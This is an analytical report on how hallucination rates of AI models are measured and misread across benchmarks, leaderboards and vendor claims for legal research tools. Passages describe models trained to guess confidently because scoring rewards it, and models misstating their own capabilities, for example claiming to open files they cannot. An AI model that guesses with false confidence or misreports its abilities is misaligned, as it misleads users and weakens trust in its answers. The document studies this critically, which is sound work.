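Moving Carbon from medium to high reasoning nearly triples its hallucination rate, but the increase involves few answers. At high reasoning, Carbon did not correctly answer about 1,260 of the 3,000 questions, and 11% of those is roughly 140 wrong answers. If that total was about the same at medium, a 4% rate would mean about 50 wrong answers. The difference of about 90 answers is only 3% of the test. The rate may rise because more reasoning leads the model to answers that seem good enough to give, including on questions where it would otherwise have abstained.

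Argon's rate changed even more, although the reasoning setting stayed the same. On September 30, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% at high reasoning, with 50% accuracy and a net score of 42. Four weeks later, on version 1.1 of the test, the rate was 4%, with 48% accuracy and a net score of 46. Argon's wrong answers fell from about 7.5% of all questions to about 2%.

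For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the saturated questions and those it had made public, added new questions, and revised those that were ambiguous or had errors. Removing the saturated questions can't explain much of Argon's drop. Nearly every capable model answers them correctly, so removing them lowers accuracy but barely changes the hallucination rate.

The other changes to the questions may explain the drop. For example, correcting a wrong reference answer stops the test from marking a model as hallucinating when it gives the right one. But GPT-6 Astra's rate barely moved on the new questions, from 51% to 50%. Across all models, net scores fell by a mean of 2 points and a median of 0.6, while Argon's rose by 4. Google was still rolling Argon out to selected users, so it may also have changed the model between the two tests. A reader who compared the September and October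 figures without noticing the version number could conclude that Google had almost eliminated Argon's guessing in a month.

The effect of changing the grader is harder to establish. Jackson and colleagues originally chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview because its grades matched human grading more closely than those of three other models, including GPT-5. Artificial Analysis switched to GPT-5.6 Luna on August 6, 2026. It says more robust grading raised scores slightly, but it gives the size of the effect only for the Intelligence Index.

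The hallucination rate has a weight of 5% in the current version of the index. If the weight was similar in August, a ten-point rise in the rate would have lowered a model's index score by only about half a point.

There are hints that individual results changed. Claude Fable 5 had a net score of 40 in June, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and 43 on its board in mid-August. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gave a hallucination rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5 at launch. On the August board, Opus 5 had an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37 at its highest setting. It therefore answered 24% of all questions wrongly, out of the 39% it didn't get right, for a hallucination rate of about 62%. A twelve-point rise would be large, but The Decoder didn't give the reasoning setting, which could explain some or all of the difference.

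Part of the score for Anthropic's newest models can come from another model. Anthropic's "fallback" mechanism sends requests with possible safety problems to an older Claude model. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on scientific questions from AA-Omniscience and similar tests. The board marks the Fable 5.2 results as including a fallback. A buyer who turns the mechanism off, or whose questions seldom trigger it, is using a somewhat different system from the one Artificial Analysis tested.

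### The case for the measure

The launch results show why it helps to measure guessing separately from accuracy. GPT-5 at high reasoning and xAI's Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. But their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, respectively, so GPT-5 got about 49% of all questions wrong and Grok 4 about 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered slightly fewer questions correctly, 36%, but guessed much less and had the highest net score.

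The hallucination rate also measures a behavior that developers can change without teaching a model more facts. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were generally more accurate but didn't consistently hallucinate less, and that some small models were better than their size would suggest at declining questions they couldn't answer.

A model can get a very low hallucination rate by answering almost nothing. One that refused every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the launch tests. None of those models came close to refusing everything, but very small models have since had some of the lowest rates. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest in August, at 1%, and LFM3-1.7B is third on the current board at 8%, ahead of Carbon at high reasoning. Readers therefore need to see accuracy alongside the rate, and Artificial Analysis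 gives accuracy twice as much weight in its index.

The net score combines the two, but it is based on the assumption that one wrong answer cancels one right answer. Jackson and colleagues consider halving the penalty in a future version, which would change some rankings. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and hallucination rate of 50% imply that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly. Carbon at high reasoning answered 58% correctly and just under 5% wrongly. Carbon leads by 6 points with the full penalty, but with half the penalty they are about level, with Carbon at 56 and Opus at 57. If a wrong answer does as much harm as five right answers do good, which seems plausible for drug doses, Carbon scores about 35 and Opus about −21.

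An overall score also hides differences between subjects. When the benchmark launched, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 led in business; and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis advises buyers to choose a model for their use case rather than the overall leader.

The results seem repeatable, since net scores barely varied when Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models. Net scores on the public and private questions have a correlation of 0.991, which also suggests that developers haven't gained much by training on the public ones. Some of that agreement is by design, however, because Artificial Analysis adjusted the new public set so that accuracy and hallucination rates would match those on the private questions. A public set drawn at random would have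 been a better test.

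## OpenAI's hallucination rates: hard test questions and ordinary use

OpenAI has published hallucination rates for some of its models on both hard test questions and ordinary ChatGPT prompts, and the two rates can differ by a factor of eight.

### PersonQA and the 2025 headlines

On April 16, OpenAI (2025) published a system card, a report on a model's safety tests, for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. On a test called PersonQA, the hallucination rate was 33% for o3, 48% for o4-mini and 16% for the older o1. Journalists presented these results as if the newer models hallucinated more in general. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* named the test but said o4-mini hallucinated "almost half the time".

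PersonQA is a set of questions about people, with publicly available facts as the answers. OpenAI grouped it with tests that "aim to elicit hallucinations", so the 48% hallucination rate applies to questions meant to provoke errors. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) couldn't find more details about the test and wasn't sure that the increase deserved dozens of headlines.

OpenAI's own explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The figures in the card support this:

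| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 25% | 36% | 57% |

The last two rows can be calculated from the first two. OpenAI describes PersonQA as a measure of accuracy on attempted answers, but o1's right and wrong answers add up to only 63%. Both rates therefore appear to be shares of all questions, and the rest are presumably mostly abstentions.

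On that reading, o3's rate was double o1's partly because o3 attempted 92% of the questions and o1 only 63%. When o3 answered, it was wrong 36% of the time, compared with 25% for o1, which is worse but well short of double. The change was also smaller on SimpleQA, the card's other hallucination test, where o3 got 51% of the questions wrong and o1 got 44%.

### How OpenAI chose the SimpleQA questions

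SimpleQA has about 4,300 short factual questions, each with a single correct answer. *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI made it. The question writers saw four answers to each question from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a different question if all four were correct. A second person then answered each question independently, and the researchers kept only the questions on which the two people agreed.

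Selecting questions this way can greatly raise an error rate. Suppose a model always answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 100 wrong. Its error rate over all 1,000 questions is 5%. Suppose we then keep only the questions it gets wrong at least once in four tries. The 900 reliable ones drop out, and about 94 of the other 100 remain. If the model answers those 94 again, its error rate is 50%.

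The effect should be weaker for a model that wasn't used to select the questions, because it won't have exactly the same weaknesses. But a fact obscure enough that GPT-4 gets it wrong is likely to be difficult for other models too.

Google researchers later found that SimpleQA had some incorrect reference answers, many near-duplicate questions and too many questions on certain topics. For *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), they removed duplicates, balanced the topics, resolved conflicts between sources and revised the grader's instructions, leaving 1,000 questions. A model is now less likely to be marked wrong for a correct answer. But the researchers also wanted the new set to be challenging, so its questions are no closer to what people ordinarily ask.

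### Ordinary ChatGPT prompts

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also measured errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a system that combines a fast model, gpt-5-main, with a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. The rates below come from the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which compares four models that could all search the web.

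| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

On ordinary prompts, o3, the subject of the alarming headlines in April, was about as reliable as GPT-4o. Of its answers, 22% had a major error, less than half its 51% error rate on SimpleQA. The gap was much wider for gpt-5-thinking, which got 40% of the SimpleQA questions wrong without browsing but made a major error in only 4.8% of its answers to ordinary prompts.

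Question difficulty doesn't fully explain these gaps. The models could look things up for the ordinary prompts but not for SimpleQA, and the answer-level rate excludes minor errors.

At least with these tests, buyers can't estimate the hallucination rate in ordinary use by dividing the hard-test rate by a fixed number. The SimpleQA rate is about 2.3 times the answer-level rate for o3 and about eight times for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI did use a fixed divisor for gender stereotypes in the o3 card. It tested the model with over 600 prompts that it had chosen to be about ten times harder than normal traffic, and divided the results by ten.

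The claim-level and answer-level rates are also easy to misread. An average answer from gpt-5-thinking had about 7.5 claims, and 4.5% of claims were wrong, or roughly one wrong claim for every three answers. Yet only 4.8% of answers, about one in 21, had a major wrong claim, so most of the wrong claims must have been minor or concentrated in a few answers. Someone who needs every detail to be right could find errors in far more than 4.8% of answers.

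The grader was another language model with web access. OpenAI had people check claims independently, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch errors people missed. That may be right, but disagreement on a quarter of the claims leaves a lot of room for error in a rate of 4.5%.

In December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 with an *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). According to Aigazine, a small AI news site, the update gave GPT-5 Thinking a hallucination rate of 1.1% by claim and 7.3% by answer, again on prompts meant to resemble ChatGPT conversations. Since August, the rate by claim had fallen by three quarters, while the rate by answer had risen by half. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader, the browsing setup or the way it splits answers into claims. A reader who saw only one of the two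 rates would get the wrong idea about whether GPT-5 had improved.

The size of a reported improvement also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Aigazine reported that GPT-5.2 had reduced hallucinations by "roughly 30 to 40 percent". The share of answers with a major error fell 34%, from 8.8% for GPT-5.1 to 5.8% for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.1 had been worse than GPT-5, and the reduction compared with GPT-5 was 21%.

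OpenAI has reported some improvements only as relative reductions. Claimer's *Public evidence library* lists two for GPT-5.5 Instant, compared with GPT-5.3 Instant: 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations where users had flagged errors. A cut of 52.5% could take a rate from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to just under 1%, so a hospital can't tell from the reduction alone how many errors to expect.

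### GPT-6 Astra and another 4.2%

For its next generation of models, OpenAI went back to difficult prompts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a hallucination test made from anonymized ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings. It later reported similar improvements for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

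OpenAI warns readers not to treat these rates as hallucination rates in real use, because it deliberately chose conversations prone to errors. In its description of the test, OpenAI doesn't identify the grader or give the number of conversations.

Even the comparison between models may be skewed, because a test made from one model's mistakes favors any other model. For example, two models might each make errors in 500 of the same 10,000 conversations, with 250 of those 500 in common. If the test consists of the 500 that the first model got wrong, and both models repeat their mistakes, the first will have an error rate of 100% and the second 50%, although they are equally reliable. How much this helps Astra depends on which earlier models produced the conversations. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect elsewhere in the card, where it says older models' poor results against jailbreaks are expected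 because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models.

Press attention went to a different rate. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, called the 4.2% Astra's "reported hallucination rate".

But the benchmark may measure misleading claims that a model makes about its own abilities, such as saying that it can open a file when it can't, rather than ordinary factual errors. OpenAI lists it under alignment, and the announcement describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of such claims. OpenAI says Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate its capabilities, which is close to the ratio of 12.2% to 4.2%. The company doesn't say that the benchmark and this evaluation are the same test, but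 it seems likely.

By coincidence, 4.2% is also the rate that Voss reported for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but the two tests have almost nothing in common.

The Astra figure wasn't stable either. Forlini found from archived copies of the announcement that the rate dropped from 4.2% to 2% within hours of the launch on September 3 and was back at 4.2% by the next evening. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. A spokesperson said most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. Noise of that size could be nearly as large as the 4.2% rate itself. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card didn't give the number of test items, which anyone outside OpenAI would need to calculate a confidence interval.

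The scores in the announcement are also each model's best at any reasoning setting. Astra now has a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for it in November.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

OpenAI has also argued that the way the industry scores its tests makes hallucination worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which has three OpenAI authors, presents the argument.

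Their argument starts with facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, that follow no pattern a model could use to work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the researchers expect a model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its initial training, unless it abstains.

The second part explains why later training doesn't fix this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train models to guess every time. OpenAI wrote in a post quoted by Futurism that most evaluations score models in a way that "encourages guessing rather than honesty about uncertainty".

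OpenAI's example compares two small models on SimpleQA:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer model, even though it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model is still unreliable, since 54% of the answers it gives are wrong, but it is much better at declining to answer.

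Kalai and colleagues don't think extra hallucination tests will solve the problem while the most popular benchmarks still reward guessing. They want those benchmarks to penalize errors and to tell the model how large the penalty is. The instructions would ask the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer would earn one point, an abstention nothing, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, then on average answering is worth

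*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. At 60%, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. The net score on AA-Omniscience, which deducts one point per error, corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

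Changing the benchmarks probably wouldn't remove every incentive to guess, because some incentives are commercial. Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that people used to confident answers would abandon a chatbot that often said it didn't know. Xing also pointed out that measuring uncertainty takes extra computing, which is expensive for a service with millions of users. These arguments are weaker for a hospital or a law firm, where one confident error can do more harm than many abstentions.

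More fundamentally, a threshold only works if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested four methods of detecting hallucinations from signs of uncertainty and found that they were generally better at separating stable answers from unstable ones than right answers from wrong ones. A model that has learned a popular myth and repeats it every time may be confident enough to pass any threshold.

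### Stable rates, unstable answers

Ganesh and colleagues mainly studied prompt multiplicity, their term for when different versions of a prompt produce about the same overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They tested 16 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. To vary the prompts, they shuffled the answer options for some benchmarks, reordered the worked examples before the question for others, and used software to reword the text for one.

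On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat had an accuracy of about 35% regardless of how the researchers ordered the options, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point. But reordering the options changed its answer at least once on 61% of the questions. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had nearly the same accuracy, the figure was only 31%, a difference that a table of error rates would not show.

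The two kinds of error need different remedies. On a question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options, so a doctor who asked twice might notice the problem. The Instruct version kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, and asking again would only have reinforced the mistake.

These are small, old models, and shuffling multiple-choice options isn't much like rephrasing a question to a chatbot. Also, the share of questions with a changed answer can only grow as researchers try more versions of the prompt. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current products, but in a newer test, Google researchers found related behavior in current models.

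Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that need the same skill but change details such as names, order or layout. Every model answered every prompt six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four prompts in a family four times.

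| Model | One attempt right | All four attempts at a prompt right | All 16 attempts at a family right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Astra makes nearly all its errors on the same few prompts, which it fails almost every time. If its errors fell at random, it would get four attempts in a row right on about 91% of prompts (0.978 to the fourth power), but the actual figure is 97.5%. Running Astra again would therefore rarely fix a mistake. Flash-Lite is much less consistent, and it gets at least one of four attempts right on 84% of prompts.

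The 92.4% soon became a misleading headline rate too. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, wrote that the best model still fails "one in thirteen easy questions" on repeated tries. One in 13 is the failure rate for whole families, each with four questions and 16 attempts. For a single question asked four times, Astra's failure rate is one in 40.

A set of easy questions can also be biased. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in a panel of five to seven got it wrong, much as OpenAI had done for SimpleQA. They acknowledge that their prompts aren't a uniform sample of everyday queries. Most of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting prompts, which limits the bias against any one model, but the models' error rates on easy questions in general are probably lower than those in the study.

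The researchers kept a family of prompts only if at least three of four people had solved its original prompt without tools. Even on those original prompts, people were right only 91% of the time. Astra scored higher than 91% on the full set.

The error rate here also depends on the task mix. Images accompany 58% of the prompts, and about 73% of the wrong answers come from misperceiving an image. Carbon got all 16 attempts right for 97.5% of the families that test math and rule-following, but for only 69.9% of those that test vision.

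## Three models on five leaderboards

A comparison table from November 2026 lists leaderboard results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each model comes first on at least one measure.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience net score (higher is better) | *42* | 46 | *48* |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 50% | 4% | 50% |
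| Vectara hallucination rate | *8.7%* | *12.1%* | *9.9%* |
| FACTS Score (higher is better) | *78* | *72* | *67* |

The figures in italics are unconfirmed because they come only from the comparison table, not from the organizations that run the tests. The reasoning settings behind them are also uncertain. The other four are Artificial Analysis' figures from October 2026 for version 1.1 of its test. Its current board still lists Argon at 4% at the high reasoning setting. None of the three models has a confirmed score on SimpleQA Verified, Google's cleaned-up version of OpenAI's recall test, or on HalluHard, a test of longer conversations with citations.

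### The four parts of FACTS

Google DeepMind (2025) launched the FACTS suite in December 2025 with Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science competitions. Kaggle runs the models and keeps some of the prompts private. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe its four parts:

| Part | What the model has to do | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Write a long answer using only a supplied document | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, averaged |
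| Parametric | Answer a short question from memory | Gemini 2.5 Pro, three times, averaged |
| Search | Answer a harder question with a search engine | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Multimodal | Answer a question about an image | A model with a list of facts written by people |

As with SimpleQA, the researchers selected for difficulty. The 2,104 Parametric questions reflect what many users wanted to know, but the researchers favored the least common topics and kept only questions that all five screening models got wrong. For Search, they dropped any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. To answer one of the remaining 1,884, a model must find and add the birth years of three boxers from the 1960 Olympics. Every model uses the same search engine, Brave. This makes the comparison fair, but a product that a company buys may use a different search tool.

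The grading can be strict. In the Multimodal part, a response has to include the essential facts and contradict nothing. One model gave every essential fact about a mural but got the color and position of the artist's signature wrong, so its response failed. In the Grounding part, a response fails if it makes even one unsupported claim, or if it is vague and doesn't address the request.

The Grounding graders are also fairly inaccurate. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters, who had judged 68 of 320 responses to be inaccurate. The published figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the inaccurate responses and GPT-5 caught 46. Gemini passed 83% of the accurate ones and GPT-5 passed 73%. If the graders did equally well on the leaderboard, a model that never made a mistake would score about 78%, and one whose every response was wrong would still score about 42%. The best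 score at launch was 74%, close to the 78% expected of a perfect model. But OpenAI's o3 scored 36% and o4-mini 29%, both below the 42% expected of a model that is always wrong. Either the graders are harsher on some models' answers, or they disqualified many of these two models' responses as unhelpful.

The FACTS Score is the plain average of the four accuracy percentages, so each part counts for a quarter, even if a buyer cares little about images. Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with a score of 68.8, the average of 69.0 for Grounding, 46.1 for Multimodal, 76.4 for Parametric and 83.8 for Search.

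All 15 models in the launch table have scores for all four parts, and Cheng and colleagues give no rule for a model that lacks one. Averaging only the available scores would be misleading, because some parts are much harder than others. Without Multimodal, Gemini 3 Pro's average would be 76.4. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on both Search (85.56%) and Parametric (78.93%). Those two scores average 82, which is higher than Astra's unconfirmed 78 but leaves out the parts that test images and documents. The FACTS figures for Astra, Argon and Opus are comparable only if each one covers all four parts.

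### HalluHard and its citations

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 950 opening questions for *HALLUHARD*: 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about coding. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, each based on the conversation so far. The tested model therefore gives three answers per conversation, and it has to cite sources for its factual claims.

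For the first three subjects, an automated grader splits each answer into claims and looks up the sources, reading the full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist, the citation misdescribes the source, or the source doesn't support the claim. A true statement with the wrong citation is therefore a hallucination. In coding, the grader looks for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist, and a single one fails the whole answer. The leaderboard's average combines three rates per claim with one rate per answer, so it isn't strictly a percentage of either claims or answers.

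To save money, Fan and colleagues ran only 100 of the 250 questions in each of the first three subjects and checked up to five claims per answer, which gives at most 1,500 claims per subject for each model. They ran all 200 coding questions. They also had two postgraduate students check about 120 claims from ten answers about research. The grader agreed with the students on whether the source was real and correctly cited for 97% of the claims, and on whether the source supported the claim for 88%. This sample is small and covers only one of the four subjects.

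Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search. These are their hallucination rates:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
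| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The benchmark's website, *HalluHard*, and the paper's list of contributions both give a rate of about 30% for the two models with search. That matches the table for Opus, but the table lists 38% for GPT-5.2, so someone who read only the summaries would think the models performed equally.

Search also reverses the order of GPT-5.2 and Opus. GPT-5.2's average is six points lower than Opus's without search and eight points higher with it. In the research questions, search cut bad references to 6% or 7% of claims for both models, but GPT-5.2's sources failed to support 52% of its claims, compared with 30% for Opus. Fan and colleagues think the likely reason is that Claude cited more encyclopedias while GPT cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open. Some of Opus's advantage may therefore come from citing sources that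 are easier to read, and those sources wouldn't suit a scientist who needs the original papers.

The board has no results for Gemini with search, because the grader couldn't open the links that Google's search tool returned. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46% with reasoning off and 26% at high reasoning, while Opus 4.5's stayed near 45% at every setting tested.

### How similar the rankings are

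Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two tests rank the same models, from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relationship, to −1 for exactly the reverse. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then without ties the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*)

The table below applies this formula to the FACTS launch scores, the HalluHard results and the three current models.

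| Rankings compared | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding and Multimodal | 15 | 0.54 |
| FACTS Multimodal and Parametric | 15 | 0.54 |
| FACTS Grounding and Parametric | 15 | 0.28 |
| FACTS Parametric and Search | 15 | 0.23 |
| FACTS Grounding and Search | 15 | 0.04 |
| FACTS Multimodal and Search | 15 | −0.10 |
| FACTS Score and HalluHard without search | 5 | 0.70 |
| Vectara and FACTS Score | 3 | 0.50 |
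| AA-Omniscience net score and Vectara | 3 | −0.50 |
| AA-Omniscience net score and FACTS Score | 3 | −1.00 |

With 15 models, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the first two pairs reach that, both narrowly. How well a model stuck to a document barely predicted how well it used a search engine. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, ranked second for Grounding and last for Search.

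The other rows are much weaker evidence. The five models on both FACTS and HalluHard are Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random orderings of five models would give a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, and the observed correlation drops to 0.5 if we use GPT-5's HalluHard result with thinking turned off. With three models, one random ordering in six is an exact reversal. The last three rows also depend on unconfirmed scores.

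### Why Astra, Argon and Opus change places

The two AA-Omniscience measures rank the models differently because Argon abstains far more often. If the net scores in the comparison table are correct, Opus gave about 17 more right answers per 100 questions than Argon and 15 more wrong ones, so its net score is slightly higher. Astra gave about 13 more right answers than Argon but 17 more wrong ones, so its net score is the lowest.

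A net score based on 3,000 questions has a margin of error of two or three points, so Opus's two-point lead over Argon could be due to which questions happened to be in the test.

On FACTS Parametric, the same answers can produce very different rankings depending on how abstentions are treated. The benchmark's main measure is accuracy, which rewards guessing, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5 mini declined 68% of the questions and came 14th of 15 on accuracy. Under Artificial Analysis' formula, its hallucination rate would be about 20%, the lowest. Gemini 3 Pro came first on accuracy but almost never declined, so its hallucination rate would be about 94%, the third-highest. Across the 15 models, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.59.

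Vectara's test gives the model the article and measures only whether its summary adds anything the article doesn't support, so caution about answering from memory helps little. Argon can therefore be the most cautious of the three models about recall and still have the worst rate for summaries. With 7,731 articles, each rate has a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so the order is unlikely to be due to chance, though the grader's mistakes could still affect it.

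Three of the four parts of FACTS give the model an image, a document or a search engine, which could explain why Astra comes first there despite having the lowest net score on AA-Omniscience. It is less clear why Argon beats Opus on FACTS but loses to it on Vectara. Images may be the reason, since Gemini models took the top two places in the Multimodal part at launch, while the best Claude model came ninth. Confirming this would require the scores for Argon and Opus on each part.

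### Choosing the nearest leaderboard

Buyers may be able to avoid this problem by ignoring the overall winner and using the leaderboard closest to the intended job. The recall tests give some support for this approach. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-5 on SimpleQA Verified when Google introduced that test, and also on FACTS Parametric, using the same kind of score. On FACTS Search, GPT-5 led by 14 points, so a buyer who wanted a model to look things up would have been right to disregard the recall tests.

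The advice works less well for faithfulness. o3 scored 100 for avoiding "faithful" hallucinations in the University of Hong Kong ranking but came 14th of 15 on FACTS Grounding. Gemini 3 Pro missed the top 25 on Vectara's new test but was practically level with the second- and third-placed models on FACTS Grounding. All of these tests are supposed to measure whether a model sticks to its source, but they use different documents, instructions, graders and definitions of failure. A buyer can't easily tell which of these differences matter for a particular office.

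Even on the right leaderboard, a buyer has to choose the right metric. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on FACTS Search, at 84%, and gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 70% correctly but got just 8% wrong, because it declined far more questions. A researcher who can keep looking after an "I don't know" might reasonably prefer Sonnet.

The leaderboard closest to a buyer's task is more useful for ruling models out than for choosing between good ones. Suppose a law firm wanted a model with web search in early 2026 and checked HalluHard's legal questions. It could safely have ruled out GPT-5 nano, which had a hallucination rate of 77% without search. But with search, Opus 4.5 had a rate of 33.0% and GPT-5.2 had 35.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. The eight-point gap between their averages comes from the research and medical questions,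 which the firm's lawyers might never ask.

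## Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

A law firm can buy a finished legal research tool instead of choosing a model itself. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated the US market for these tools. In late 2023 both began selling AI tools that search a legal database before answering, and both told lawyers that this prevented hallucinations. Researchers at Stanford and Yale tested three such tools in spring 2024 and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses, depending on the tool.

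### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023 with a promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, Serena Wellen, a vice president at the company, called these citations "100% hallucination-free". The promise covers only the citations, not the answers. A linked citation leads to a real document, but that document might not support the sentence that cites it. Wellen also wrote that "our promise is not perfection" and that no generative AI tool could be 100% accurate. A law firm partner who remembered only "hallucination-free" would expect far more than LexisNexis had promised.

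Thomson Reuters was less careful. In the company's *Legal research meets generative AI*, a product director defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false" and said, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, then said on a podcast that searching a database first "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". The longer quotation in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) shows that Dahn meant made-up cases and statutes, which are only a small part of what the product director's definition covers.

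### The Stanford test

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only the company's own legal practice guides and articles. For comparison, the study ran the same questions on OpenAI's GPT-4 without a database.

The researchers preregistered the study by filing their 202 questions with a public registry before running the test. This stopped them from dropping questions that the tools answered well or adding ones that they knew would cause trouble. They slightly reworded 15 questions after registering them, but leaving those out lowers the legal tools' hallucination rates by only one or two percentage points.

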